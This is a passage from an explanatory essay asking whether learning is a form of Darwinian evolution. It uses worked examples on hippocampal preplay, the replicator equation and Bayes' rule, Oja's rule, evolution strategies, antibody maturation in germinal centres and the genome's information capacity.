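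Some of the components have been observed. Experiments that control neurons with light have found groups of neurons that behave like attractor networks in the visual cortex of awake mice. When part of the sensory cortex loses its normal input, some neurons there take on the response properties of others, which the 2012 review counts as a minimal case of copying. Memories can also move between brain areas. In one kind of eye-movement learning, the memory trace forms first in the cerebellar cortex and is later found in the vestibular nuclei, in the brainstem, though nobody yet understands how it gets there. But a lineage requires more than a single transfer, and none of these cases shows a pattern that makes several copies or passes its errors on to them.

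A convincing experiment would have to track an arbitrary feature of an activity pattern from one group of neurons to another. Researchers could stimulate the first group so that, for example, one cell fired late, and then record from the second. If the second group came to produce the same feature, and kept producing it after the first fell silent, it would have received a copy. Blocking the connection between the groups should prevent this. If it didn't, both groups might simply be responding to the same input. The second group would also have to pass the feature to a third, and patterns that led to more reward would have to spread further than others.

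Fernando and colleagues predicted in 2008 that their circuit-copying replicators would lie at right angles to orderly projections outside the sensory areas, such as those between the hippocampus and the neighbouring entorhinal cortex. They warned that careful experiments would be needed, because nothing in a neural network appears to replicate.

### Dragoi's preconfigured sequences

Recordings from the hippocampus come closest to showing that the brain generates its own supply of candidates. The hippocampus contains place cells, each of which fires when an animal is in a particular spot. As a rat runs along a track, its place cells fire in order, and during later rest they often fire in the same order again, much faster. Neuroscientists call this replay. George Dragoi and Susumu Tonegawa reported that some of these sequences also occur before a rat first enters the track, which they called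 preplay. *Internal operations in the hippocampus* gives an average correlation of about 0.75 between the firing order in preplay and replay and the order on the track, where 1 would mean exactly the same order or its exact reverse.

*Topological Schemas of Cognitive Maps and Spatial Learning* concludes that the hippocampus draws its sequences from an existing pool. Hamidi and Deacon report that Dragoi went further in 2023, suggesting that hippocampal networks come ready to generate short patterns of activity, which experience then selects and modifies. This is good support for selection from an existing pool, and it resembles Changeux's pre-representations. It does not show that the patterns reproduce, because in preplay and replay the same cells repeat a sequence at different times without passing it on to other cells.

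The stock of sequences may not need a special explanation either. *Intrinsic dynamics of randomly clustered networks generate place fields and preplay* describes a simulation in which neurons formed random, overlapping clusters. Preplay arose without any stored map of the environment, and applying the same analysis to published rat recordings supported the result. A brain could therefore start with many usable sequences, none of them descended from another.

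Other work shows brains producing and narrowing down candidates. In *Generative replay underlies compositional inference in the hippocampal-prefrontal circuit*, people had to work out how building blocks fitted together in a figure, starting from one stable block. The earliest sequences of brain activity led to the stable block from all the other blocks, including some that were absent from the figure. Later sequences involved only blocks that were present, and the last ones, between about 1.6 and 3.5 seconds, linked the stable block to its correct neighbours. An evolving population of hypotheses might narrow in this way, but so would a search that checked the possibilities in a sensible order and ruled them out.

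Replay in rats can also go beyond what the animal has experienced. *The hippocampus as a generative model* reviews cases in which replay predicts where a rat will go next. In another study, replay more often represented places that had held rewards before or that the rat had not visited recently, and it did not predict the rat's next choice. To support evolution in the strict sense, recordings of replay would need to show that one sequence gave rise to another in different cells, and that the second kept a peculiarity of the first.

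## The view that learning and evolution share one mathematics

The views so far look for something in the brain or in behaviour that evolves. A more abstract view holds that learning and evolution are both cases of one process of adaptation, because equations of the same form describe them. If that is right, the violinist's learning could be the same kind of process as evolution even if nobody finds a self-copying pattern in her brain.

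### The replicator equation and Bayes' rule

Suppose three lines of beans make up 50, 30 and 20 per cent of a field, and a drought leaves alive 20 per cent of the first line, 50 per cent of the second and 90 per cent of the third. Biologists calculate the new shares with the replicator equation:

xᵢ′ = xᵢwᵢ / w̄

Here xᵢ is a line's share of the field before the drought, wᵢ is its fitness (in this case the fraction that survives), w̄ is the average fitness and xᵢ′ is the new share. Multiplying each line's share by its fitness gives 0.10, 0.15 and 0.18, which add up to an average fitness of 0.43. Dividing each product by 0.43 gives new shares of 0.233, 0.349 and 0.419.

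Now suppose the violinist's instrument starts to buzz. She puts the chance of a worn string at 50 per cent, a loose fitting at 30 per cent and an open seam at 20 per cent. Then she notices that the buzz comes only in dry weather. She would expect that with a probability of 0.2 if the string were worn, 0.5 if a fitting were loose and 0.9 if a seam were open. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, gives her new probabilities:

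P(Hᵢ | E) = P(Hᵢ) P(E | Hᵢ) / P(E)

P(Hᵢ) is the probability of a hypothesis before the evidence, P(E | Hᵢ), the likelihood, is the probability of the evidence if that hypothesis is true, and P(E) is the overall probability of the evidence. The arithmetic is the same as for the beans. The probability of the worn string falls to 0.233, that of the loose fitting rises to 0.349, and that of the open seam rises from the lowest of the three to the highest, at 0.419.

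Harper (*The Replicator Equation as an Inference Dynamic*, 2009) and Shalizi (*Dynamics of Bayesian Updating with Dependent Data and Misspecified Models*, 2009) noticed this match independently. Harper treats Bayes' rule as a special case of the replicator equation. The equation is more general because it lets a bean line's fitness depend on how common the other lines are, for example if a taller line shades it. In Bayes' rule, fitness corresponds to likelihood, such as the chance that an open seam buzzes in dry weather, and that chance doesn't depend on how strongly the violinist suspects the string.

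Harper also argues that the connections are "not just formal coincidence". In information theory, the Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far one set of proportions is from another, and statisticians use it to measure what they gain from evidence. Harper proves that when a population is near a mix of types that mutants cannot invade, selection reduces this distance between the population and the mix at every step. If the same drought returns every year, the third line of beans will eventually fill the field, and the distance from that outcome also falls, from 2.32 bits to 1.26 after one drought and 0.67 after two.

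### Rewarded acts and synapses

The replicator equation also describes some kinds of learning by reward. *Bayesian Replicator Dynamics and the Inversion of Strict Dominance in Bimatrix Games* (2026) credits two pairs of researchers, Börgers and Sarin and Sato and Crutchfield, with showing that it fits independent agents who learn by trial and error. Fernando and colleagues describe a later result by Yonatan Loewenstein about synapses. Suppose each synapse changes according to the covariance between reward and neural activity, so that it strengthens if activity and reward tend to rise together. Loewenstein showed that the probability of each act then follows this equation, whatever the finer details of the circuit:

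rate of change of pᵢ = η pᵢ (Rᵢ − R̄)

Here pᵢ is the probability of choosing act i, Rᵢ is the average reward for that act, R̄ is the average reward over all acts, and η is the learning rate. If the violinist uses one fingering 60 per cent of the time for a reward of 0.5 and another 40 per cent of the time for a reward of 0.8, her average reward is 0.62. The probability of the second fingering rises at a rate of 0.4 × (0.8 − 0.62) = 0.072 times η, and that of the first falls at the same rate. One fingering becomes more common and the other less common, as happens with bean lines, although the only change in her brain is in the strength of some synapses.

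In 2003 Sebastian Seung proposed a different mechanism, the hedonistic synapse. A synapse sometimes fails to release its chemical messenger when a signal arrives. In Seung's model, release becomes more likely if reward follows a release, and less likely if reward follows a failure. Punishment has the opposite effects. The random failures, which Seung compared to genetic mutations, therefore act as small experiments, and over many trials the synapses change in ways that bring more reward. Fernando and colleagues accept that this is a form of hill-climbing but deny that it is Darwinian, because a successful synapse passes nothing on to other synapses.

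### Oja's rule and Eigen's equation

Many models of learning start from Hebb's rule, which strengthens the connection between neurons that are active together. On its own, the rule lets connections grow without limit, so modellers often use a version named after Erkki Oja:

Δsᵢ = λy(uᵢ − ysᵢ)

Here sᵢ is the strength of synapse i, uᵢ is the activity arriving at it, λ is the learning rate, and y is the receiving neuron's output, which is the sum of the inputs, each multiplied by its synapse's strength. The subtracted term stops the strengths from growing indefinitely.

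In 1971 Manfred Eigen published an equation for a population of molecules, such as RNA, that copy themselves with occasional errors. Each type increases through accurate copying and through mutation from other types, while a removal term keeps the total constant. Fernando and Szathmáry showed in 2010 that Oja's rule has practically the same form.

A neuron with two synapses shows how the terms correspond. Writing out y in the first part of Oja's rule gives u₁²s₁ + u₁u₂s₂ for synapse 1, before multiplying by λ. The first term depends on the synapse's own strength, so it corresponds to accurate copying, while the second depends on the other synapse's strength, so it corresponds to mutation from another type. If both inputs are 1, the strengths are 0.6 and 0.8, and λ is 0.1, then the output is 1.4. Synapse 1 gains 0.6 from the copying term and 0.8 from the mutation term, and loses 1.4² × 0.6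 = 1.176. Multiplying the net gain of 0.224 by λ gives a rise of about 0.022. By the same calculation, synapse 2 falls by about 0.017. The two strengths move closer together, which makes sense for inputs that are always active together.

In this example, "mutation" adds more to synapse 1 than the synapse's own growth does, whereas mutation in real molecules is orders of magnitude slower than accurate copying. A population of molecules with such high mutation rates would have hardly any heredity. If each input's activity stands for fitness, the comparison also requires the mutation term linking two synapses to be the product of their fitnesses. Eigen's equation can reproduce Oja's rule with the right values, but Oja's rule cannot in general reproduce the behaviour of Eigen's molecules.

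Fernando and colleagues admit that critics could fairly call this use of "mutation" a gimmick. They think forming new connections is a better counterpart to mutation, because it produces circuits that did not exist before.

De Vladar and Szathmáry went further in *Coupled Hebbian learning and evolutionary dynamics in a formal model* (2018), which combines Oja's rule with equations for mutation and selection. In this model, a neuron's chance of switching on or off serves as the mutation rate. The chance is 50 per cent when the neuron's net input is zero and about 2 per cent when it is 4. As the network learned, its connections came to reflect which changes raised fitness, so it produced more variants in those directions. Genetic mutation normally has no such tendency, so the model resembles evolution in its mathematical form but differs greatly in how variation arises.

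### Estimating a slope from random trials

Gradient descent requires calculating how the error would change with each weight. When an engineer can only run a network and score the result, an evolution strategy can in effect estimate the gradient instead. It makes small random changes to the weights, scores each one, and moves the weights in the direction of the changes that scored well.

Suppose a program has one adjustable number, x, and its score is −(x − 3)², which is highest when x is 3. A trial at x = 0.1 scores −8.41 and one at x = −0.1 scores −9.61. The scores differ by 1.2 over a distance of 0.2, so the estimated slope at x = 0 is 6. Calculus gives a slope of −2(x − 3), which is exactly 6 at x = 0. For more complicated curves, the estimate is approximate, but it improves as the trials get closer together.

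The strategy changes all of a network's weights at once, and each trial produces a single score, so one trial is not enough to tell how much each weight affected the score. Averaging over trials separates their effects. Suppose the true slope is 6 for one weight and 0 for another, and four trials change the two weights by (+0.1, +0.1), (+0.1, −0.1), (−0.1, +0.1) and (−0.1, −0.1). The score changes by +0.6, +0.6, −0.6 and −0.6. Multiplying each change in the first weight by the change in score gives 0.06 every time, and dividing by 0.1² gives the correct slope of 6. For the second weight, the products are +0.06, −0.06, −0.06 and +0.06, which average to zero. Real strategies use random changes, so the effects of the other weights cancel only roughly, and more trials give a better estimate.

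*The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning* (Frank, 2025) describes how a popular version, CMA-ES, also adjusts the spread of its trials. It explores widely in directions where the score changes steadily and cautiously where the slope bends sharply. Frank points out that strong natural selection uses up the variation it acts on, and that mutation may take a long time to restore it. CMA-ES keeps enough variation for the search to continue.

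A biologist could describe an evolution strategy as evolution, with the trials as offspring and their scores as fitnesses, while a mathematician could describe the same steps as noisy gradient ascent.

### Mutating a single network

Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020), in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, proved a closer link for a very simple kind of neuroevolution. Their procedure has four steps:

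1. Start with one network and measure its error.
2. Add a small random number to every weight. The random numbers average zero and have a standard deviation of σ.
3. Keep the mutated network if its error is no higher. If the error has risen by ΔU, keep it with probability e^(−βΔU), and otherwise return to the original.
4. Repeat from step 2.

The number β sets how strict the selection is. If β is 10, a mutation that raises the error by 0.1 has a 37 per cent chance of surviving. Whitelam and colleagues proved that as mutations become very small, the weights move as they would under gradient descent with a step size of βσ²/2, plus random noise. Averaging over many separate runs removes the noise and leaves ordinary gradient descent.

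If the program keeps only mutations that do not raise the error, the average step still points downhill, but its length no longer depends on how steep the slope is. For example, the weight in the one-weight network from the explanation of gradient descent is 2 and should be 3, so the program keeps small increases and rejects small decreases. If σ is 0.001, about half the mutations raise the weight, by 0.0008 on average. The average change is therefore an increase of about 0.0004 per mutation. Gradient descent would also increase the weight, but this program does not calculate a gradient.

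The team tested the proof on networks that learned to reproduce a wave-shaped curve. One network had 90 adjustable numbers, and another, with eight hidden layers, had 7,489. Individual runs scattered around the path of gradient descent, but averaging 100 runs of the larger network gave essentially the same network that gradient descent produced. The match weakened as mutations grew. With moderately large mutations, the networks still learned, but differently from gradient descent, and with very large ones they could not learn in any reasonable time.

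The proof covers one network, its mutated copy and a choice between them. It does not cover populations whose members exchange information, or mutations that alter a network's layout. Whitelam and colleagues say these more complicated schemes do not correspond to simple gradient descent. So the proof applies to the kind of neuroevolution that least resembles evolution in nature, which Fernando and colleagues would class as a solitary search.

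### How evolution could learn

Other researchers reverse the comparison and ask whether evolution learns. Watson and Szathmáry (2016) argue in *How Can Evolution Learn?* that learning theory may explain how evolution gets better at evolving. This has long been a puzzle because natural selection cannot favour a change for its future benefits.

The approach rests on how genes regulate one another. The World Economic Forum's *Could evolution be smarter than we thought?* (2016) gives the example of limb length. If each limb's length evolves independently, an animal can become taller only through several separate changes, and mismatched limbs may leave it worse off in the meantime. If the lengths are linked, a single mutation can lengthen all the limbs.

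The same article argues that natural selection alters the links between genes much as learning alters the connections between neurons. When selection repeatedly favours two traits together, it can also favour gene interactions that make those traits vary together, just as Hebb's rule strengthens connections between neurons that are active together. *Evolutionary Connectionism* (Watson, Mills and colleagues, 2015) extends the idea from the development of organisms to relationships between species and to how separate organisms come to reproduce as one unit.

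A neural network trained on old examples can do well on new ones that share their regularities. In an MPhil thesis, Kounios argues that selection on gene interactions can similarly prepare a population, without foresight, for conditions it has never met. The old and new environments must have something in common, or past selection may leave organisms too inflexible for the new conditions. *How evolution learns to generalise* finds that environmental noise and a penalty for maintaining connections between genes can help populations generalise, just as they help artificial networks.

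If this is right, the violinist's ancestors went through a process that was in some ways like learning, but her own learning may still differ from evolution in ways that matter. *Evolution by natural induction* (2025) describes a form of associative learning that needs no natural selection. In a network whose connections give way slightly under stress, occasional disturbances can reorganise the connections so that the network stores and recalls several patterns. A process can therefore match the mathematics of learning without any competition between variants.

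### Frank's law of learning and selection

Frank offers the most general version of the shared mathematics. His law divides any change in a set of adjustable numbers, or in the average traits of a population, into these parts:

Δθ = Mf + b + ξ

Here θ stands for the numbers or average traits. The force f measures how performance changes with each of them. The metric M sets how far θ moves in response to the force. The bias b covers other systematic changes, such as the momentum that some training methods carry over from earlier steps, and ξ is random noise.

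In natural selection, M is the variation in the population. The three neuronal groups used earlier to illustrate the Price equation had traits of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 and relative fitnesses of 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5. Their traits have a variance of 0.06, and fitness rises by 1.67 for each unit of the trait. Multiplying the two gives 0.1, the same rise in the average trait as before. Gradient descent with a step size of 0.06 on a slope of 1.67 would produce the same movement. The variation in a population therefore plays the same role as the step size, although an engineer can choose the step size, while a population is limited to the variation it contains.

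Frank fits many other methods into the law, each with its own way of obtaining M, f, b and ξ. In Bayesian updating, likelihood takes the place of fitness. Newton's method, a way of finding the top of a curve, sets M according to how sharply the curve bends. Putting the methods in one form makes it easier to see how those from different fields are related, and why an improvement to one might work for another.

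Frank derives the law from the Price equation by rearranging definitions, and writes that it is "not an empirical hypothesis", so no observation of the violinist's brain could refute it. The law also allows the distinctions that matter in her case. Frank separates learners that pass on what they have learned from those that pass on only the settings they started with, and puts biological inheritance in the second group.

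### What the equations leave out

Like the Price equation, the replicator equation can describe a change in proportions without showing that anything was copied. If three puddles held water in the same proportions as the three bean lines and kept the same fractions of it through a hot day, their shares of the water would also end at 0.233, 0.349 and 0.419, though puddles don't reproduce or learn.

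Iacovacci (2026), in *Evolution as a Process of Causal Inference*, points out that many systems have this form but do not draw inferences. He adds that the match with Bayes' rule holds only for selection without mutation in an infinite population. The match therefore leaves out genetic drift, which affects every finite population.

It also leaves out where new variants come from. A bean line absent from the field stays absent under the replicator equation, however well it would have grown, because its share is zero and zero times any fitness is zero. Likewise, if the violinist has never considered that her chin rest might be buzzing, applying Bayes' rule will not add that possibility to the ones she is weighing.

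Fernando and colleagues put the objection about copying most directly. They point out that nothing replicates when someone solves Eigen's equation on a computer. The molecules evolve, and the equation only tracks their amounts. Similarly, an equation for the probabilities of the violinist's fingerings might be perfectly accurate whether her brain copies patterns or only adjusts its synapses.

In his alternative, Iacovacci compares each mutation to an experiment in which the parent is the control and the mutant offspring receives the treatment. If the parent's fitness is 1.0 and the mutant's is 1.1, the mutation's effect is 0.1. The comparison works because the offspring is otherwise a copy of the parent and lives in the same environment. The puddles can't be compared this way because they have no parents or offspring.

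### The unifiers' reply

Those who favour a shared theory reply that the match goes well beyond the simple replicator equation. *A probabilistic interpretation of replicator-mutator dynamics* (Akyıldız, 2017) extends it to mutation. Statisticians often track something hidden that can change between observations. The cause of the violin's buzz might change overnight, for example, so before weighing today's evidence the violinist should move a little probability from each possible cause to the others. Mutation likewise moves a little of each type's share to other types.

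*Novelty and imitation within the brain* also matches chance changes in a finite population to particle filtering, a statistical method that keeps a limited number of guesses, copies those that fit the evidence and drops the rest. It matches selection at several levels, such as individuals and groups, to Bayesian reasoning with several layers of hypotheses.

These matches answer the complaint that the theory ignores mutation and drift, but they only partly explain novelty. The equations for mutation still start with a complete list of possible types. An RNA molecule 100 units long has 4¹⁰⁰ possible sequences, or about 10⁶⁰, and no real population could contain more than a tiny fraction of them. An equation can assign every sequence a share, but some physical process has to make a new molecule before selection can act on it. Similarly, the violinist could try only a tiny fraction of the possible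 fingerings of a long passage, and has to try a new one before learning can act on it.

Even so, the shared mathematics has practical value. After many rounds of copying, a particle filter can end up with nearly identical guesses. Fernando and colleagues cite work that eased this problem with methods from evolutionary computing. They also suggest that a brain might carry out Bayesian reasoning by breeding hypotheses, since a population of replicators can perform Bayesian calculations under the right conditions. But they cite another model in which ordinary changes in synapses, driven by when neurons fire, also perform Bayesian calculations. So even if experiments showed that the violinist weighs evidence exactly as Bayes' rule requires, they would not reveal which of these methods her brain uses.

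## Whether evolution requires copying, coexisting variants and undirected change

The shared equations are not enough to determine whether the violinist's learning is evolution, so the answer depends on whether successful variants must make copies, whether several variants must exist at once, and whether changes must arise without regard to their usefulness. The five views disagree about these three conditions. The antibodies the body produces during an infection are a good control case because they count as evolving even under strict definitions.

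### Antibodies as a control case

B cells improve their antibodies in germinal centres, small clusters that form in the lymph nodes after an infection or a vaccination. In one zone, the cells divide and mutate their antibody genes. *Transient silencing of hypermutation preserves B cell affinity during clonal bursting* (Pae, Schwan and colleagues, 2025) puts the average rate at about one mutation per 1,000 DNA letters per division. In the other zone, the B cells compete for signals from helper T cells. B cells whose antibodies bind the invader well tend to win and return to the first zone to divide again.

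DeWitt, Vora and colleagues (2026), in *Replaying germinal center evolution on a quantified affinity landscape*, ran this process many times from the same starting point. They gave mice B cells that all carried the same antibody, immunised them with the chicken protein it binds, and sequenced 8,744 cells from 119 germinal centres 15 or 20 days later. They also measured the effect of nearly every single change to the antibody. Of 4,145 changes, 1,474 at least halved its binding or the amount that reached the cell surface, while only 149 at least doubled its binding. Even so, in 117 of the 119 germinal centres the median cell bound the protein better than the original did, and by day 20 the average improvement was about tenfold. In simulations with mutation but no selection, binding fell to about a fifth of its original strength.

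All this takes place within three weeks, and the results are lost when the animal dies, so neither speed nor loss at death can rule learning out as evolution. Mothers in some species pass on some of the defences that past infections produced, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, but the young soon lose these as they develop their own. Anyone who denies that the violinist's learning is evolution has to identify something that dividing B cells have and her brain lacks.

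### What copying adds

Maynard Smith's conditions include multiplication and heredity, and Hull and colleagues require replication. The philosopher Frédéric Bouchard requires none of these. His main example is the quaking aspen, which *Evolution by means of natural selection without reproduction* (Papale, 2020) discusses. An aspen sends up new trunks from its roots, and a grove of more than 100 acres can be a single connected plant. Bouchard argues that such a plant succeeds by lasting for thousands of years, so fitness should measure persistence. In his view, reproduction is only one way to persist.

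The biologist W. Ford Doolittle has applied the same idea to clades, groups made up of an ancestral species and all its descendants. Some clades outlast others, whether or not we say that clades have offspring. If differences in persistence are enough for evolution, then the synapses that survive pruning in the violinist's brain have evolved, and so has any habit that outlasts competing habits.

*Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* (Arthur, 2026) shows that improvements can build up in a single object that never reproduces. Its example, adapted from Dawkins, is a lock with 23 wheels of 26 letters each and one correct combination. Opening it by trying one random combination a second would take about 10²⁵ years. If each wheel stays put once it shows the right letter, the expected time falls to about ten minutes (23 × 26 seconds) when the wheels are solved one at a time, or about a minute and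 a half when all the unsolved wheels spin at once. A billion people trying random combinations on a billion locks would still need about 10¹⁶ years. Keeping partial successes therefore matters far more than having a large population, and the lock keeps them without copying anything.

However, each wheel of the lock stops as soon as its letter is right, so something must detect which letters are correct. Few learners have that advantage. When the violinist plays a passage badly, she hears one result of dozens of movements, and she may not be able to tell from the sound which of them to keep. Selection among copies needs no such detector, because a B cell multiplies or dies along with all its mutations, good and bad.

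Copying also creates more places where the next improvement can happen. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith explains this in *Philosophy of Biology* (2014) with a set of genes that needs only one more mutation to produce an eye. Suppose the mutation occurs in one carrier in a million per generation. If there is always only one carrier, the average wait is a million generations, but if selection has raised the number to 100,000, the wait is about ten. Selection can therefore help explain the origin of a trait as well as its spread. Edelman's neuronal groups lack this benefit, since a group that becomes more active is still only one group.

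Papale makes a related objection to Bouchard. A population whose members persist but never reproduce can only shrink, and will probably die out before any member accumulates several improvements. Persistence then explains which members are left, but seldom how anything new arose. The aspen avoids this problem because its trunks produce new trunks, which vary and do well or badly. Papale counts this as reproduction among the parts.

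*A chemostat model for evolution by persistence*, which defends selection among clades, likens a clade to a clone of bacteria in a chemostat, a vessel with a steady flow of nutrients in and liquid out. The clone persists without reproducing, but its cells divide all the time. As in the previous example, the thing that persists has parts that multiply. The violinist's brain also persists, but its mature neurons do not multiply.

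Papale nevertheless thinks that a population can evolve adaptations without parents and offspring if something replenishes it and it retains the effects of past selection. In the songbird's brain, stem cells replenish the neurons but pass on nothing that made the earlier ones useful. Synapses are a better candidate because brains keep growing new ones and the surrounding circuit might preserve what worked, for example by making new connections more likely to form beside useful old ones. Improvements could then accumulate even though no synapse copies another.

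### Whether one changing system can be a population

Only one lock exists at any moment, so it is hard to see what variants selection could act on. Arthur answers that the lock's successive states differ in how long they last. When no letters are right, a spin of all 23 wheels has a 59 per cent chance of getting at least one right. When 22 are right, the chance of getting the last one is only 4 per cent. The state with more correct letters therefore lasts longer, and in Arthur's scheme this takes the place of leaving more offspring.

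But the better state lasts longer only because fewer improvements remain. It doesn't compete with the worse state, which has already gone. B cells in a germinal centre do compete for the same signals at the same time, and several lines can mutate in different ways in parallel. If one line accumulates harmful mutations and dies out, the others carry on. A single system has no such reserve unless it stores a record of its earlier states.

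Arthur's framework can also describe a population of finches as one system. The population is the entity, the list of its members' beak sizes is its state, and states with many well-shaped beaks last longest. This description is accurate even though there are still many finches. Any population can be redescribed in this way, so describing the violinist's brain as one changing system does not show whether it contains a population.

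Variants can also coexist without competing. *Defining Paradigm Darwinian Populations* (2022) treats competition to reproduce as a core attribute of populations that undergo natural selection in the fullest sense. But *Philosophy of Biology* points out that when rabbits spread through Australia, many of the less fit multiplied along with the fittest, because for a time there was room for all of them. Selection can change the proportions of variants in such a population before its members have to struggle for resources.

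The violinist's two fingerings compete for use in performances, but she never plays both at once. Her brain may store both at once, though, in which case the stored patterns could form a population.

### What "blind" variation means

Campbell's formula for learning calls for *blind* variation. If "blind" meant that all changes are equally likely, antibody mutations would not qualify. DeWitt and colleagues measured natural mutation rates in disabled antibody genes, which mutate but make no protein, so selection cannot affect the result. A change's frequency in the germinal centres correlated much more strongly with how easily it arises (0.67) than with how much it improves binding (0.22). The team also identified 64 useful changes that require more than one DNA letter to change within the same group of three, and only 1.8 per cent of the cells carried any of them.

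"Blind" variation can still be regulated. A B cell that receives a strong signal divides many times in a row, with no test of its antibody in between. After ten divisions at the usual mutation rate, only about 18 of its 1,024 descendants would keep the original version of one main antibody gene. Pae and colleagues sampled cells from 12 such bursts and found that an average of 32 per cent had kept it. Their other experiments showed that B cells largely stop mutating while they divide rapidly.

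B cells therefore influence where and when mutations occur, but a mutation does not become more likely because it would improve binding to the current invader. The mutations are "blind" in this sense, which is the one that matters for comparing evolution with learning.

Selection does not require blindness even in this sense. Hull and colleagues list variation as an element of selection without specifying that it must be blind, and nothing in their cycle depends on its being so. If a plant breeder could order promising mutations from a laboratory, she would still be selecting when she grew the plants and bred from the best. *Philosophy of Biology* allows that natural selection can work on variation that already tends towards useful traits. The word "blindness" is also misleading, because mutations have ordinary causes and follow patterns.

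Direction does affect how much selection explains. If most new variants are harmful, as with antibodies, selection accounts for nearly all of the improvement, but if most are helpful, much of the improvement is due to whatever produces them. The violinist's practice includes both blind and directed changes. When her finger lands in a slightly different place by accident and the note sounds better, the variation was blind. When she hears that a note is flat and moves her finger up the string, the change is directed, because she can tell from the error which way to move.

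Gradient descent works like her deliberate correction. In the one-weight network, random mutation produces as many decreases as increases, but gradient descent calculates from the error that the weight should rise, and raises it. Standard gradient descent also involves no selection between variants, because it does not test the new weight against the old one and keep the better.

Arthur disagrees and counts gradient descent as cumulative selection. He argues that the program usually calculates each step from a random sample of the data, and that the weights change less as they approach their best values, so good states last longer. But random sampling does not by itself make the direction of change random. If three samples gave slopes of −16, −18 and −20, a step size of 0.01 would raise the weight in every case, by 0.16, 0.18 or 0.20. Samples may give steps in opposite directions when the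 weight is nearly right, but the program still does not select among them.

The second reason would also apply to processes that involve no selection. For example, a marble in a gently shaken bowl spends most of its time near the bottom because of gravity. Arthur grants that a great many processes might fit his conditions, but he hesitates to call them all "learning", since people don't learn a language such as French by making random sounds until a French speaker replies.

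### Godfrey-Smith's scale

Instead of asking whether a population evolves by natural selection, yes or no, Godfrey-Smith (2009), in *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection*, asks how Darwinian it is. O'Connor (2012), in a review of the book titled *Peter Godfrey-Smith*, lists five of the properties he uses:

- H, the fidelity of heredity, is how reliably offspring resemble their parents.
- V is how much variation the population contains.
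- α is how strongly its members compete.
- C, continuity, is high if small changes in a member make only small differences to its fitness.
- S is how far differences in reproduction depend on the members' own characters, such as the length of a limb, and not on outside events, such as a lightning strike.

Populations that score high on these properties are paradigm cases, which can evolve new and useful structures. Others are marginal, and a population can move along the scale. When single cells evolved into many-celled bodies, for example, a body cell's success came to depend mostly on outside factors, which lowered S and made the cells less Darwinian.

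Pruning and antibody maturation also differ in S. In the experiments with chicks' extra limbs and kittens' closed eyes, circumstances mattered more than any difference between the cells themselves. But a B cell outcompetes others largely because of the antibody its own genes encode.

O'Connor doubts that a single score can capture some of these properties. Suppose small changes always have moderately unpredictable effects on fitness in one population, while in a second population half of them have no effect and the rest have wildly unpredictable effects. The two populations could have the same average C but would evolve differently. Godfrey-Smith responds by settling for rough scores, such as high and low, and treating the scheme as an aid to thinking. O'Connor replies that rough scores would not distinguish these two populations either, but still finds the scheme useful for a broad overview.

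The table below gives rough scores for the three disputed conditions and for whether small improvements can accumulate. The evidence on brains doesn't allow more precise ones.

| Process | Do successful variants make copies? | Do variants coexist? | Is variation undirected? | Do improvements accumulate? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural selection | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Yes |
| Antibody maturation | Yes, when B cells divide | Yes | Yes, though some changes arise far more easily | Yes, within one lifetime |
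| Synaptic pruning | No | Yes | Disputed: synapses may form at random or where activity guides them | Not in one round; possibly if new synapses build on old ones |
| Operant learning | None known; acts recur | Not as acts, but the brain may store alternatives | Partly | Yes, as shaping shows |
| Copied neural patterns | Yes in simulations; not observed in brains | Yes in simulations | Mostly, in simulations | Yes in simulations |
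| Gradient descent | No | No | No | Yes |

Gradient descent accumulates improvements without copying, coexisting variants or undirected change, which weakens the argument from shaping. Skinner's experiments with rats show that operant learning, unlike sieving, is cumulative, but a process can be cumulative without being evolution.

*Philosophy of Biology* distinguishes processes in which successful variants reproduce from those in which a more central mechanism retains them. It puts trial-and-error learning in the second group because the brain registers a good result and later generates similar acts, rather than the successful act producing them itself. The book also argues that natural selection can build systems that improve by other means. Human brains evolved, for example, but people can reason and plan, so they can reject a bad idea without trying it out.

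### Which disagreements observation could settle

Some of the disagreements are about words, and settling them would not change any recording from the violinist's brain. Bouchard and Papale both accept that aspen trunks sprout, vary and die, but they disagree about whether to call this growth or reproduction. Arthur would let biologists reserve the word "evolution" for populations that reproduce, as long as they accept that selection can be cumulative elsewhere.

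Whether brains copy patterns is a question of fact. DeWitt and colleagues could reconstruct family trees of B cells because mutations accumulate down a line of descent, so cells that share a late mutation usually share the earlier ones too. If patterns of activity descend from one another, their quirks should nest in the same way, with some patterns sharing one quirk and a smaller set of these also sharing a second. If a single circuit generates all the patterns, a change in that circuit should alter many of them at once and leave no such tree.

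Coexistence is harder to test. If the violinist injures a finger and immediately plays the passage with a different fingering, her brain may have already stored several fingerings. But a single network can store many patterns, so the quick switch would not show that the fingerings had been competing, let alone multiplying.

The two sides of the dispute over direction make different predictions about new synapses. If activity only selects among them, they should form as often in useless places as in useful ones, but those in useful places should last longer. If activity guides their growth, more of them should form in useful places from the start. To test this, an experimenter would have to record synapses as they appear, before any vanish, and compare animals learning a task with animals that make the same movements for rewards unrelated to what they do. Like the disabled antibody genes,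 the second group would serve as a control, showing where new synapses form when their usefulness makes no difference.

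## How far the genome governs what a brain learns

A violinist's genes may control how practice changes her brain, even though practice does not change the genes themselves. A common objection is that the genome is far too small to hold instructions for everything a brain comes to contain. The genome is indeed too small for that, but its size rules out less genetic control than people often suppose.

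### Why the genome cannot list every synapse

The human genome has about 3.1 billion base pairs, the units of DNA. Each can take one of four forms, so it holds two bits of information, and the whole genome holds at most 6.2 billion bits, or less than a gigabyte. Identifying one of eight things takes three bits, because 2³ = 8, and identifying one of the brain's roughly 86 billion neurons takes about 36. Listing a target neuron for each of the brain's roughly 10¹⁴ synapses would therefore take about 3.6 × 10¹⁵ bits, more than half a million times what the genome can hold.

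In *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn* (2019), the neuroscientist Anthony Zador does the same calculation with rounder figures. He puts the shortfall at a factor of a million or more, though his figures give about 600,000. The difference doesn't affect the conclusion. Even the marbled lungfish's genome, which is more than 40 times the size of ours, would be thousands of times too small.

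A full list of neural connections would fit in the genome of a simpler animal. The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, calculate that a table of which neuron connects to which would take about 90,000 bits, while the worm's genome can hold about 200 million. The wiring is largely the same from one worm to the next.

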